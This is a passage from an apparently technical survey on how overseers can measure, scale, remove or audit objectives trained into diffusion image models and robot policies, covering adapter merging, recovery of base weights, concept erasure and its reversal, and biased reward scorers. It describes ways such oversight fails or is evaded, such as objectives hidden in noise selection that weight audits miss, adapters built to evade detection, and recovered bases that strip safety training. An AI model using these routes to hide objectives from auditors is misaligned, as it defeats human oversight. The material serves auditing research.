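Halving the weight change keeps 42% of the effect in this example. If fine-tuning had lowered both weights from 1 to 0.5, halving the change would keep 58%, so an overseer can't tell in advance whether the edit will do too much or too little. The discrepancy nearly disappears for small changes. If both weights increase by 0.01, halving the change keeps 49.9% of the effect. The theory that $w=0.5$ acts like doubling the KL coefficient therefore applies only roughly to $\lambda=0.5$, and best to models that fine-tuning changed little.

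Scaling the weights still has practical advantages. The edited model runs one network per step instead of two, and the overseer can release it in place of the original, so everyone who downloads it gets the weaker objective.

An overseer can also edit only some parts of the weight difference. Singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, each with a singular value that gives its size. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) discards the pieces whose values fall below a threshold, to repair abilities that fine-tuning damaged in language models. This would probably do little to remove an objective, because it keeps the largest pieces, which in image adapters best reveal what the developers trained in, as the experiments on reading adapters show.

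### One adapter per reward

Developers can train a separate adapter for each reward, then combine the adapters in a weighted average called a *rewarded soup*, with weights they choose. In *MapReduce LoRA*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how much of each reward's gain remains after averaging. They used Flow-GRPO to train three adapters for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, one each for GenEval (placing the right objects), PickScore (human preference) and text rendering.

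Their own method repeats the averaging. It trains the three adapters, adds their average to the base model, then trains three new adapters starting from zero. The results below are for four such rounds.

| Model | GenEval | PickScore | Text accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.68 | 21.78 | 0.601 |
| GenEval adapter alone | 0.93 | 21.85 | 0.654 |
| PickScore adapter alone | 0.76 | 23.36 | 0.716 |
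| Text adapter alone | 0.68 | 21.80 | 0.934 |
| Rewarded soup, equal weights | 0.79 | 22.28 | 0.805 |
| MapReduce LoRA, four merges | 0.90 | 22.55 | 0.923 |
| One model trained on all three tasks | 0.91 | 22.07 | 0.942 |

The soup kept 44% of the gain from the adapter specialised in GenEval, 31% for PickScore and 61% for text. Repeated merging kept 88%, 49% and 97% respectively. Training one model on all the rewards did very well on GenEval and text but kept only 18% of the gain on PickScore.

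The soup's scores are close to the averages of the three specialists' scores, which are 0.79, 22.34 and 0.77, so the mismatch between scaling weights and scaling outputs seems to have been modest here. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments with Stable Diffusion 1.5, however, averaging weights improved the rewards far less than combining outputs did.

When two adapters are mixed, their effects don't scale in proportion to their weights. With the GenEval adapter alone, text accuracy was 0.658 in this set of tests. Giving the text adapter half the weight raised it to 0.838, which is 65% of the way to the text specialist's score. The same mixture scored 0.82 on GenEval, 56% of the way from the text specialist's score to the GenEval specialist's. An overseer who halves an adapter's weight should therefore measure the remaining effect rather than assume it has halved.

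The soup in the table comes from the first round of the same experiment, so MapReduce LoRA had more training (7,400 steps for GenEval, against the soup's 4,100). Repeated merging evidently helps even without extra training, because in a second comparison with equal total steps, ten merges beat a single merge by about 12% on GenEval and 11% on text accuracy.

Chen, Wang and colleagues also argue that the process converges to the optimum of the average reward. This isn't true in general, because each round moves the adapters only part of the way toward their own optima. Suppose the model has a single weight $x$, and the two rewards are $-x^2$ and $-3(x-1)^2$. The average reward is highest at $x=0.75$, but with the largest step size their argument allows for these rewards, repeated merging settles at 0.67. Merging gives the steeper reward less influence than averaging the rewards would, so an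 overseer can't tell from equal merging weights exactly which combined objective the model follows.

Repeated merging also makes it harder for the overseer to control each objective separately. In the first round, text accuracy without the text adapter was 0.66 with the GenEval adapter alone and 0.72 with the PickScore adapter alone. In the third round, it was 0.85 in both cases, because the earlier text adapters were already part of the base. Someone who kept every adapter from every round could subtract all the text adapters, but the other adapters were trained with those in place. Each round also resets the reference model used for the KL penalty, so, as with Kang and colleagues' changing reference, no single coefficient relates the final model to the original. The one-time soup is the better choice for a developer who wants objectives to remain separable, although it achieves considerably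 lower reward.

### Estimating missing base weights

A developer may release only merged models and keep the base model private. A single merged model isn't enough to work out the base weights, but several LoRA models made from the same base often are. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, call their method Spectral DeTuning. It looks for one shared matrix $W$ and a low-rank change $M_i$ for each model $W'_i$:

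$$\min_{W,\,M_1,\dots,M_n}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl\|W'_i-(W+M_i)\bigr\|^2 \qquad \text{with}\quad \mathrm{rank}\,M_i\le r$$

The first guess for $W$ is the average of the models. The method subtracts this guess from each model and keeps the $r$ largest components of the remainder as an estimate of that model's adapter. It then subtracts the estimated adapters from the models, averages the results to get a better guess for $W$, and repeats. This works because each adapter can change the matrix in only a few directions, and different adapters usually change different ones. The models therefore still match the base in most directions.

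Spectral DeTuning needs neither training data nor images from the models. Horwitz and colleagues tried it on five Stable Diffusion 1.5 adapters from a public sharing site. They compared pictures from the recovered and original base models using LPIPS, a measure of visible difference that is zero for identical pictures. The fine-tuned models had an average distance of 0.514 from the original. Averaging their weights reduced this to 0.482, while Spectral DeTuning reduced it to 0.009. With six adapters of different ranks, up to 100, the distance was 0.073.

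The image experiments used adapters trained on particular subjects and styles, and none was trained on a reward. In the closest test, eight versions of the language model Mistral-7B fine-tuned on preference data were enough to recover the base model with high precision. The calculation depends on the rank of the weight change, not its purpose, so it should also work for reward-trained image adapters, given enough of them.

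An overseer who doesn't have the true base model can still judge whether the recovery succeeded, because the part of the models that the fit left unexplained correlated almost perfectly (0.994) with the actual error. The overseer can also detect a model that was made from a different base. When Horwitz and colleagues added an adapter made from Stable Diffusion 1.4, its difference from every other model had full rank, whereas differences between models with the same base had low rank.

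The method recovers only the weights that the models last had in common. If a company trains an objective into its base model and then makes five LoRA variants from it, the estimate will be of the company's base model, which still contains the objective. The method also doesn't cover models whose developers trained all the weights. An overseer could use the method to remove an unwanted objective, but others could use it to remove a safety behaviour, which is why Horwitz and colleagues present it as an attack.

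### Keeping the objective in a separate network

Developers can make a trained objective easy to remove by leaving the original weights unchanged. Jensen and Sadat's guidance adapters do this, and other designs do it for rewards.

Yang, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Controller*, freeze Stable Diffusion 1.4 and train a small side network whose output they add to the frozen model's noise prediction:

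$$\varepsilon_w(x_t,c,t)=\varepsilon_{\text{base}}(x_t,c,t)+w\,s_\theta\bigl(\mu_{\text{base}}(x_t,c,t),c,t\bigr)$$

The side network $s_\theta$ receives the prompt, the noise level and the base model's proposed mean for the next sample, $\mu_{\text{base}}$. The strength $w$ multiplies the side network's output rather than its weights, so it has the same meaning as when a sampler combines two complete models. But the side network has only 12 million parameters, so running it alongside the base model takes little extra compute. Its output equals the score difference up to a known factor, so the overseer can measure what training added without running a second full model.

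Yang and colleagues compared this design with LoRA under three training methods. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the trained model's picture beat the original model's, according to a network that predicts human preferences.

| Training method | Side network alone | LoRA alone | Both, trained separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating preferred images | 0.667 | 0.577 | 0.696 |
| Weighting generated images by reward | 0.682 | 0.611 | 0.709 |
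| PPO, with a KL penalty | 0.696 | 0.905 | 0.932 |

The side network leads in the first two rows partly because the researchers tried several strengths for it, up to 10, and reported the best result, while LoRA had no such setting. Despite this advantage, the side network is far behind LoRA in the third row, which uses PPO. PPO is the training method most like DDPO and Flow-GRPO, so a developer who wants a removable objective may have to accept a much weaker one. Combining the two designs gives the best scores, but setting $w=0$ then leaves the LoRA part active.

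Chen, Wang and colleagues tried to store each objective in something even smaller, a single new prompt token. They trained one token for each reward so that the frozen base model, given the token, would imitate the corresponding adapter. Leaving the token out of the prompt switches the objective off. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a single token kept 32% of the adapter's gain on GenEval, 17% on PickScore and 7% on text.

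*Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025) leaves a robot's denoising network unchanged and trains a small network to choose its starting noise. With a deterministic sampler, the robot's state and the starting noise determine the action. Suppose negative noise makes a robot pass an obstacle on the left and positive noise makes it pass on the right. Ordinary sampling produces both routes. If the right-hand route earns more reward, the small network learns to supply positive noise in that state.

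This was enough to change real robots' behaviour substantially. A policy for putting a cube in a bowl succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts before training and 9 of 10 after. $\pi_0$, a general-purpose robot policy with 3.3 billion parameters, improved from 5 to 18 successes out of 20 at turning on a toaster. Returning to randomly sampled noise restores the original policy exactly.

An auditor could easily miss an objective of this kind because the denoising network has its original weights, so the weight difference and the score difference at every noisy sample are both zero. The auditor has to inspect the code that supplies the noise or compare the actions of the complete systems. They would learn little from the chosen noise alone, because different noise vectors can produce nearly the same action.

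One version of the training procedure produces something much more readable, a critic $Q(s,a)$ that estimates the total future reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The critic learns from the rewards the robot received, so it doesn't have the unknown offset in each state that makes a reward recovered from a policy's score ambiguous. However, the robot doesn't need the critic to act, so a developer can release the system without it. In the version Wagenmaker and colleagues used on real robots, the critic takes noise vectors as input instead of actions, so an overseer would have to run the policy on each vector to find the corresponding action.

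### Reading an adapter from its weights

An overseer can remove an adapter without any idea of what it does. Reading it is harder, and one obstacle is that the two stored matrices are not unique. Multiplying $B$ by an invertible matrix $G$, and $A$ by its inverse, changes every number in the file but leaves the product the same:

$$(BG)(G^{-1}A)=BA$$

Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) solve this in *W2T* by using the singular value decomposition of $BA$, which is essentially the same for every such pair. They trained a network on the decomposed weights of many Stable Diffusion adapters to predict attributes of the faces each adapter had learned from. Given one adapter with an attribute and one without, the network scored the first higher about 90% of the time. For a simple network trained on the raw matrices, the figure was 52%, hardly better than chance. For attributes of birds, the figures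 were 74% and 48%.

Other work also finds that adapter weights contain a lot of information. *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (Liu, Takikawa and Jacobson, 2024) groups adapters by artistic style from their weights alone, including adapters not used to develop the method. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024) estimates how many images were used to train an adapter. *Adapters as Data* (2026) edits individual attributes of an adapter that depicts a person.

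A classifier like Han and colleagues' needs adapters with known labels, so it can't name an objective missing from those labels. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the adapter and its base model. It searches for a prompt that brings out whatever the adapter was mainly trained to draw.

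The search relies on how strongly an adapter responds to different inputs. If $\sigma_j$ are the singular values of the weight change $\Delta W$ and $v_j$ the corresponding input directions, the size of the response to an input $z$ is

$$\|\Delta W z\|^2=\sum_j \sigma_j^2\,(v_j^{\top}z)^2$$

With singular values of 3 and 1, an input of length 1 along the first direction produces a squared response of 9, and one along the second produces 1. The method converts candidate words into the vectors the network would receive and, without generating images, looks for prompts whose vectors line up with the leading directions. It then generates images for the shortlisted prompts with and without the adapter, and picks the prompt whose adapter images are consistent, resemble those from other promising prompts, and differ from the base model's.

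For an adapter trained on pictures of Brad Pitt, the best prompt included fragments such as "bradldpitt". Qiu and colleagues measured the distance between the resulting pictures and the true concept in image features, and counted 0.3 or less as a match. Across three kinds of concept on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average distance was 0.114, compared with 0.383 for the best other method that also started without knowing the concept. Using the adapter's two smallest directions instead of its two largest raised the distance to 0.398, which is good evidence that the largest directions encode the concept.

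The task was harder when the developers' captions used a meaningless string instead of the concept's readable name, with the average distance rising from 0.129 to 0.252. The researchers also tested an attack in which they trained adapters to spread their changes over more directions. Among the adapters that could still draw their concept, only 4% escaped detection. This is encouraging, but they tested only one such attack, and a developer who knew the method in detail might evade detection more often.

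The adapters in these tests all contained a person, a character or a style, and an adapter trained on a reward may be much harder to read this way. A person's name identifies the prompts on which the adapter matters, but an adapter that makes image files small would affect every prompt, so there may be no word that brings out the objective. The method also examines only the parts of the adapter that receive text, while a preference for smooth backgrounds could act mainly on image features. Training adapters on different known rewards, such as file size, would show whether each adapter's reward can be identified from its weights.

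Qiu and colleagues tested only adapters that the user loads separately, so merged adapters are another gap. An overseer with the base weights could subtract them from the merged weights to recover the change, then apply the same search to it. But if several objectives had been merged, the leading directions of the sum might not belong to any one of them. In the two-by-two example, the sum stretches every input equally, so it has no leading direction.

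## Removal by further training: restored guidance and erased concepts

Without the base model, the adapter file or enough related models to estimate the base weights, an overseer has to train a model further to remove anything from it. Independent developers have done this to restore ordinary guidance to distilled image generators. Researchers have done it to stop image models from drawing a particular person, object or style, a practice called *concept erasure*. Removing a reward objective is a different task, but it would involve many of the same difficulties.

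### Retraining FLUX to restore guidance

nyanko7, in *Flux-dev-de-distill*, ran guidance distillation the other way round, with a frozen copy of FLUX.1-dev as the teacher. The student started from the same weights, minus the part that reads the guidance scale $w$, and learned to make separate predictions with and without the prompt. In effect, training reduces

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl\|\bigl[v(x_t,\varnothing) + w\bigl(v(x_t,c)-v(x_t,\varnothing)\bigr)\bigr] - v_{\text{teacher}}(x_t,c,w)\Bigr\|^2$$

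for values of $w$ between 1 and 4. It took about 12 hours, with 150,000 photographs and 6,000 steps of 32 images each.

Training has to vary $w$, because at a single scale different pairs of conditional and unconditional predictions can give the same guided output. The teacher's outputs also have to follow the guidance formula. If they imply an unconditional prediction of 1 for one prompt and 2 for another at the same noisy sample, the student will settle on a value in between, because it makes only one blank-prompt prediction for that sample.

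According to nyanko7, true classifier-free guidance works again in the resulting model. The evidence on the model's page is example pictures, with no measurements.

ostris, in *OpenFLUX.1*, started from FLUX.1-schnell, which makes a picture in one to four steps and has no guidance scale at all. The maker says that the distillation has been "mostly trained out", that the model uses ordinary guidance, and that a scale of 3.5 seems to work well. In reply to a question from stduhpf, in *Confused about the need for CFG*, another user describes the model as a heavy fine-tune that accepts negative prompts and works with 20 or more steps. With guidance, a picture now takes at least 40 network evaluations instead of at most four. This project also came without measurements.

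Neither maker could compare the result with the original model. FLUX's developer, Black Forest Labs, distilled FLUX.1-dev from a model with private weights and has not disclosed which teacher it used for FLUX.1-schnell, as Ziv and Sharif (2026) note in *Haste Makes Waste?*. The makers could see that guidance had an effect again, but they couldn't check whether the two predictions matched those that distillation had merged.

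*Images Talk Back* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a new guidance method on a de-distilled FLUX model. With ordinary guidance at 3.5, the model scored 0.666 on GenEval, the object-placement test. The original FLUX.1-dev scored 0.670 in *SenseFlow* (2025), with 50 sampling steps instead of 28, but only 0.360 when Yang and colleagues turned off its built-in guidance by setting the scale to 1. Restored guidance therefore seems to improve composition about as much as built-in guidance does. A stricter test would be to run the de-distilled model at $w=1$, where it should also score about 0.36 if it learned the teacher's conditional prediction.

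Jaret Burkett, who publishes as ostris, has also worked outside the FLUX family, making *Z-Image-De-Turbo* by fine-tuning Z-Image-Turbo on its own generated pictures. The developer's page for *Z-Image-Turbo* lists Z-Image as its base model, so in this case someone could compare the de-distilled model's scores with those of Z-Image.

De-distillation would do little to remove a trained objective. If Z-Image-Turbo had been trained to favor smooth skin, its pictures would show it, and a model trained on them would learn it again. A student that copies FLUX.1-dev's outputs would likewise learn any objective reflected in them. Both procedures change how the model samples while trying to preserve the images it produces. To remove an objective, the overseer needs a training target that doesn't contain it.

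### Erasure by negative guidance

Concept erasure constructs such a target from the model itself. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which needs only the name of the concept $c$. It aims for the distribution

$$p_\theta(x)\ \propto\ \frac{p_{\text{original}}(x)}{p_{\text{original}}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

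where $p(c\mid x)$ is the probability that picture $x$ shows the concept and $\eta$ sets the strength. This is an exponential tilt with the reward $-\log p(c\mid x)$ and a KL coefficient of $1/\eta$. Taking the gradient of the logarithm and applying Bayes' rule gives the target score

$$s(x_t,\varnothing) - \eta\,\bigl[s(x_t,c)-s(x_t,\varnothing)\bigr]$$

which is the formula for classifier-free guidance with $w=-\eta$. If the original model predicts 3 with the concept as its prompt and 1 with a blank, the target at $\eta=1$ is −1. The edited model learns to return this target when the prompt names the concept. ESD is thus guidance distillation at a fixed negative scale, with a frozen copy of the model as its own teacher. It uses no outside images and takes 1,000 training steps on one sample each.

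The choice of weights to train determines how broadly the edit applies. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the picture. It mostly affects prompts that name the concept, so it suits erasing a single artist's style. ESD-u trains the other layers and also affects prompts that don't mention the concept.

Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-u to erase ten kinds of object, one per model. On average, the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased object fell from 78.2% to 12.6%. Its accuracy on the nine other kinds also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. French horns almost disappeared, but the classifier still recognised a church in 54.2% of pictures, compared with 73.8% before, because the model had mainly stopped drawing crosses. In models trained to stop drawing nudity, increasing the erasure strength $\eta$ from 1 to 10 raised the share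 of cases removed from 83% to 92%, but the reduction in accuracy on ordinary objects grew from 7% to 34%.

### Concepts that return by accident

The removal often doesn't survive ordinary further training, although Gandikota and colleagues presented it as permanent. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then fine-tuned it on random material of the same general kind, excluding what they had erased. After erasing 100 celebrities, for example, they trained on pictures of other celebrities. The table shows how often the unwanted content appeared before and after this fine-tuning, for four of the seven methods they tested.

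| Method | 100 celebrities | Three kinds of object | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14% → 95% | 19% → 99% | 55% → 84% |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69% | 0% → 100% | 32% → 88% |
| MACE | 4% → 39% | 5% → 3% | 28% → 32% |
| UCE | 0% → 0% | 2% → 3% | 65% → 67% |

ESD and EraseDiff both erase concepts by fine-tuning, and further fine-tuning reversed most of that erasure. UCE instead calculates new cross-attention weights directly, so that a celebrity's name acts like a general phrase such as "a person". This edit was very durable for names and objects, but it never removed most of the unsafe content, probably because violence or harassment isn't tied to a few words that an edit can redirect.

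Some erased concepts also came back when the prompt asked for something else. A model that had lost cars drew a car when the prompt asked for an aeroplane. An overseer who tests only prompts that name the erased concepts would miss this. After MACE was used to erase ten celebrities, erased concepts began to return after only 20 training steps on 250 samples.

Suriyakumar and colleagues explain the effect with a linear model, in which one matrix $W$ predicts the noise and erasure sets $W$ to zero along the concept's directions. Fine-tuning on other material pushes $W$ in other directions, but these are rarely at exact right angles to the erased ones. If an update has length 10 and a tenth of it lies along an erased direction, $W$ moves by 1 there. In the notation used earlier for adding noise, where $a_t$ multiplies the clean sample and $b_t$ the noise, their lower bound on the change is

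$$\|\Delta W_{\text{erased}}\|\ \ge\ \frac{2\,b_t\sqrt{\gamma}}{a_t^2\,\lambda + b_t^2}$$

Here $\gamma$ measures the overlap between the two sets of directions, and $\lambda$ is the largest variance of the fine-tuning data along the erased ones. With $a_t^2=0.9$ and $b_t^2=0.1$, reducing $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.1 makes the bound about five times larger. Training on pictures that hardly vary in the erased directions therefore does not protect, as long as some overlap remains. The bound gives only the size of the change and doesn't explain why a network that has "forgotten" a face should recover that face after training on pictures of other people.

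### Destroyed or only avoided

A likely explanation is that the network never lost the ability to draw the face. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) distinguishes *avoidance*, in which a model steers away from a concept it could still draw, from *destruction*, in which it can no longer draw the concept. Prompting the model with the concept's name can't distinguish the two, because the concept is missing from the image in both cases.

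In one of their tests, the original model denoises a picture of the concept for the first 10 of the usual 50 steps, and the erased model finishes it. When the original model ran all 50 steps, a classifier found the concept in 78% of the pictures.

| Method | Concept found, ordinary prompt | Concept found, finishing a picture | Accuracy on unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
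| ESD-x | 3.6% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

All five methods look successful with an ordinary prompt, but the first three evidently leave much of the knowledge intact. After ten steps the picture already has a rough layout, which helps any model finish it, but the low figures for the last two methods show that a layout alone is not enough. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to make pictures of the concept less likely, damages unrelated concepts most.

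An overseer without a base model could use the task-vector method because it creates its own weight difference. The trainer fine-tunes the model toward the concept, measures how the weights changed, and moves the original weights the opposite way. Even this method left traces of the concept, since the edited model still recognisably filled in a masked part of *Starry Night*.

UCE lasted longest under unrelated fine-tuning, yet it leaves the most knowledge behind. These results are compatible because redirecting a name doesn't affect the network's ability to draw the face, and training on other faces does little to change what that name means. Overseers therefore need different tests for whether a removal will last and whether it is complete, since passing one is little evidence of passing the other. When researchers deliberately retrain an erased model on the missing concept, the concept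 often returns quickly, as *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) and *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) report, though *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) found large differences between methods.

### Erasure in few-step models

ESD calculates its target from the difference between the model's predictions with and without the concept. Distillation can distort both predictions, so erasure may work less well on a distilled model. Ziv and Sharif tested this with models that need only four steps. SD3.5 Turbo is a distilled version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, and they made FLUX SCFM from FLUX.1-dev using a lighter form of distillation. They tried to erase nudity and counted how often a detector still found it in images generated from 1,000 explicit prompts. They designed the DICE method for few-step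 models.

| Model | No erasure | ESD | EraseAnything | DICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Large, 28 steps | 24.3% | 8.2% | 14.8% | |
| SD3.5 Turbo, 4 steps | 32.3% | 15.0% | 29.9% | 3.2% |
| FLUX.1-dev, 50 steps | 25.6% | 5.7% | 8.2% | |
| FLUX SCFM, 4 steps | 32.8% | 8.4% | 16.3% | 5.3% |
| FLUX.1-schnell, 4 steps | 23.5% | 17.9% | 16.1% | 4.6% |

ESD and EraseAnything, a more recent method for flow matching models, both left more of the concept behind in the few-step models. Erasing the concept from the teacher before distilling it didn't close the gap. Training an erasure adapter on the teacher and loading it into the student came closest to closing it. An overseer with access to both models could use this approach.

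Ziv and Sharif found that the gradients for speed training and erasure training are almost exactly at right angles, so the two don't pull the weights in opposite directions. They then measured the erasure direction, which is the prediction for "nudity" minus the prediction for a blank prompt, on 1,000 noisy versions of real images. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average similarity between the erasure directions of SD3.5 Turbo and SD3.5 Large was only 0.30. Between FLUX.1-schnell and FLUX.1-dev it was 0.07, although FLUX.1-dev may not be schnell's teacher, so some of that difference may reflect two different models. Between the lightly distilled FLUX SCFM and its teacher, it was 0.64. The direction was also longer in the distilled models, by up to five times in schnell.

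Ziv and Sharif name baked-in guidance as a main cause. It explains the length of the difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions well, because folding guidance at $w=2$ into the conditional prediction doubles that difference if the unconditional prediction doesn't change. But baked-in guidance alone wouldn't change the direction of the difference, so the cosine similarity would stay at 1.

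The researchers' measurements fit this reading. Raising FLUX.1-dev's guidance input from 1 to 3.5 made the direction 3.6 times as long, close to the 3.5 that the guidance formula predicts, but increased its similarity to schnell's direction only from 0.055 to 0.068. The rotation must come mostly from something else, perhaps from the unconditional prediction, which distillation never trains directly but changes through shared weights. The close match in length is also some evidence that FLUX.1-dev follows the guidance formula, on which *Flux-dev-de-distill* depends. The extra length is not clearly harmful, either. When the researchers removed it by training EraseAnything on FLUX.1-dev at $w=1$, the detector found nudity in 13.8% of pictures instead of 8.2%.

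Few-step models were also more fragile. The same small change to the weights or the noisy input altered SD3.5 Turbo's predictions about twice as much as SD3.5 Large's, and FLUX.1-schnell's four to five times as much as FLUX.1-dev's. The few-step models were most sensitive near pure noise, where methods that train on the model's own sampling steps take many of their examples.

DICE trains a LoRA adapter with the ESD loss but changes the inputs to which the loss is applied. The frozen few-step model first generates a finished picture of the concept, and the trainer then adds noise at a level drawn uniformly from the whole range, so that training no longer concentrates on the noisiest inputs. A second loss keeps the edited model's predictions close to those of the frozen few-step model, whereas ordinary flow matching training would pull them toward a target that distillation had already moved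 them away from. A third loss, taken from EraseAnything, reduces the network's attention to the concept's word. Training takes 100 steps, or about five minutes on one H100.

The gains are large, and quality drops only slightly, with SD3.5 Turbo's score on an automatic measure of human preference falling from 0.287 to 0.283. Replacing the loss that ties the model to its frozen copy with ordinary flow matching training raised SD3.5 Turbo's detection rate from 3.2% to 12.5%. "Erased" is still a loose term, because another detector flagged 43% of SD3.5 Turbo's pictures after DICE, compared with 66% before. DICE also works with the same rotated direction that was supposed to cause the problem, so the cosine similarity can't be the whole explanation. Ziv and Sharif call their measurements diagnostic, not a full causal account.

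### From a concept to an objective

Since ESD's target is an exponential tilt, the same idea should in principle remove a reward. Treat the fine-tuned model as the new starting point and train it with the reward reversed, at the same KL coefficient $\alpha$:

$$p_{\text{fine-tuned}}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{r}{\alpha}\right)\ \propto\ p_{\text{base}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r}{\alpha}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{r}{\alpha}\right) = p_{\text{base}}$$

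Ideal training restores the base model's behaviour even when nobody has its weights. In the bell-curve example, the fine-tuned model is $\mathcal{N}(2,1)$, and training with the reward $-x$ at $\alpha=0.5$ returns it to $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$. But the overseer has to know the reward and its strength. At half the right strength the mean only falls to 1, and at twice the strength it overshoots to −2.

In *ForceForget*, Han and Li (2026) used reinforcement learning to erase unsafe concepts from Stable Diffusion. They fine-tuned the model using DDPO and a reward from an image classifier that recognises unsafe pictures. That reward alone would have allowed the model to draw anything harmless, whatever the prompt. They therefore had another network describe each picture, deleted the unsafe words from the description, and rewarded the model for pictures that matched the rest. Plain DDPO removed the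 concept too slowly, so they added a small trainable layer that alters the last four tokens of the prompt. They also rewarded similarity to "a photo of person wearing cloth", which trained a new preference into the weights that a later overseer would also have to account for.

This approach needs a program that can score the objective, while ESD needs a prompt that names it. Many objectives have no such prompt. For example, no prompt specifies JPEG file size, so ESD has no conditional prediction to steer away from. An overseer could reverse the reward in that case, since anyone can measure a file's size, but couldn't do so for an objective that nobody has identified.

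Success is also harder to recognise than it is for an erased concept. A detector can be used to check that a picture contains no church, but every picture has a file size, so the overseer would have to know what sizes the base model produced, and by assumption the base model is missing. Because the objective affects every picture, there are also no unrelated outputs on which to measure collateral damage. Even concepts have uncertain borders. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh's style should also remove Edvard Munch's.

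Concept erasure trains a small objective into a model that has already learned something else. If unrelated fine-tuning can undo that late change, it might also weaken a reward objective without anyone intending it. But an overseer who removes a reward objective by training adds another late change, and fine-tuning could undo that one first, letting the objective return. An experimenter could test this directly with the file-size models by training the small-file model back to normal sizes, fine-tuning it on unrelated pictures, and measuring whether the files shrink again.

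## Auditing an external guidance term compared with auditing a weight change

An auditor can query a separate guidance term, change its strength, replace it or switch it off without altering the generative model. With fine-tuned weights, most of these checks require the base model and give less precise answers. But a guidance term can be an opaque neural network, and interpreting it correctly isn't enough to predict what the whole system will do.

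| Check | External guidance term | Weight change, with the base model | Weight change alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the objective | Find the term in the sampling code; if it is a network, test it | Infer it from differences between the models | Infer it from behaviour, which includes inherited habits |
| Test it on chosen inputs | One evaluation returns a number | Estimate a likelihood ratio or fit a relative reward | No separate number for the objective |
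| Change its strength | Set $w$ | Combine the models' outputs or scale the weight difference | Train further |
| Switch it off | Set $w=0$ | Run the base model, losing whatever else fine-tuning added | Train further, with no reference for success |
| Replace it | Load another term | Retrain from the base model | Retrain on top of the old objective |
| Log its contribution | Save its shift at each step | Save the score difference, running two models | Nothing separate to save |
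| Confirm that nothing else steers | Inspect the generative model and the sampling code | Inspect the base model and the sampling code | The same, with no base model to compare |

A separately stored adapter falls between these cases, because a user can leave it out but can't ask it to score an output.

### Testing the reward on plans nobody has made

Planners like Diffuser offer the best case for keeping the objective outside the diffusion model's weights. Janner and colleagues kept the reward network $\mathcal{J}$ separate, so an auditor can write a plan by hand and score it with $\mathcal{J}$, even if the planner has never produced it. The auditor could compare the scores of two plans of equal length that differ only in how close the robot passes to a person, then repeat the comparison in thousands of invented rooms. Scoring a plan takes one evaluation of the network.

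An auditor can see the same preference in a fine-tuned planner mainly through the plans it generates. If the preference applies only in a rare situation, the auditor has to generate plans for that situation to see it. An auditor who has the base model can also estimate the likelihood ratio between the two models for a handwritten plan, but the estimate is least reliable for plans the base model rarely generates.

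$\mathcal{J}$ may also predict the real reward poorly on unfamiliar plans, because it was trained on the same recordings as the trajectory model. Even then, its output shows how $\mathcal{J}$ ranks those plans, and this ranking would steer the robot.

Guidance can also keep several rewards separate. In two of their block-stacking tests, Janner and colleagues combined one function for the final arrangement of the blocks with another for contact between the robot and a block. An auditor can save each function's contribution at every denoising step, whereas fine-tuning once on the sum would leave a single score difference. Some terms are also easy to read directly, such as the hand-specified objectives that *Flexible Locomotion Learning with Diffusion Model Predictive Control* (2025) combines with a learned network in a walking robot's reward.

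Comparing plans from two runs of the planner with the same random noise, one with the guidance term and one without, is a better way to measure the term's effect than looking at the size of its logged contributions. Even a small push early in sampling can determine which side of an obstacle the robot passes.

### When the guidance term is itself opaque

Image developers often steer or train their models with preference scorers such as PickScore, which are supposed to measure quality and fit to the prompt. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) tested what else affects their scores. It scored 16,000 images made by editing 100 photographs of faces, changing one of 40 labelled attributes at a time. In four of the five scorers tested, attractiveness correlated with the score more strongly than any other attribute, with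 correlations between 0.49 and 0.68.

Mannering and colleagues also found the bias when they used such scorers to steer and to train models. For steering, they used ReNO, which leaves the weights alone and adjusts the starting noise to raise a reward. For the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", the predicted attractiveness of one model's faces rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning two other models on preference scorers also made the faces they generated more attractive. An auditor with only one of those fine-tuned models might have noticed the attractive faces, but could not have traced them to the scorer.

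This test worked because attractiveness was on the list of attributes. A preference that isn't on the auditor's list may only show up when someone optimises for the reward. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo et al., 2026) also used ReNO, starting from pictures of people from different groups and using prompts that didn't mention race or gender. When the scorer was ImageReward or HPS, a classifier labelled more than 80% of the Black subjects as White after optimisation. Both scorers also generally ranked White subjects highest in sets of images that differed only in race or gender, so an auditor could have predicted this change by querying the scorers directly.

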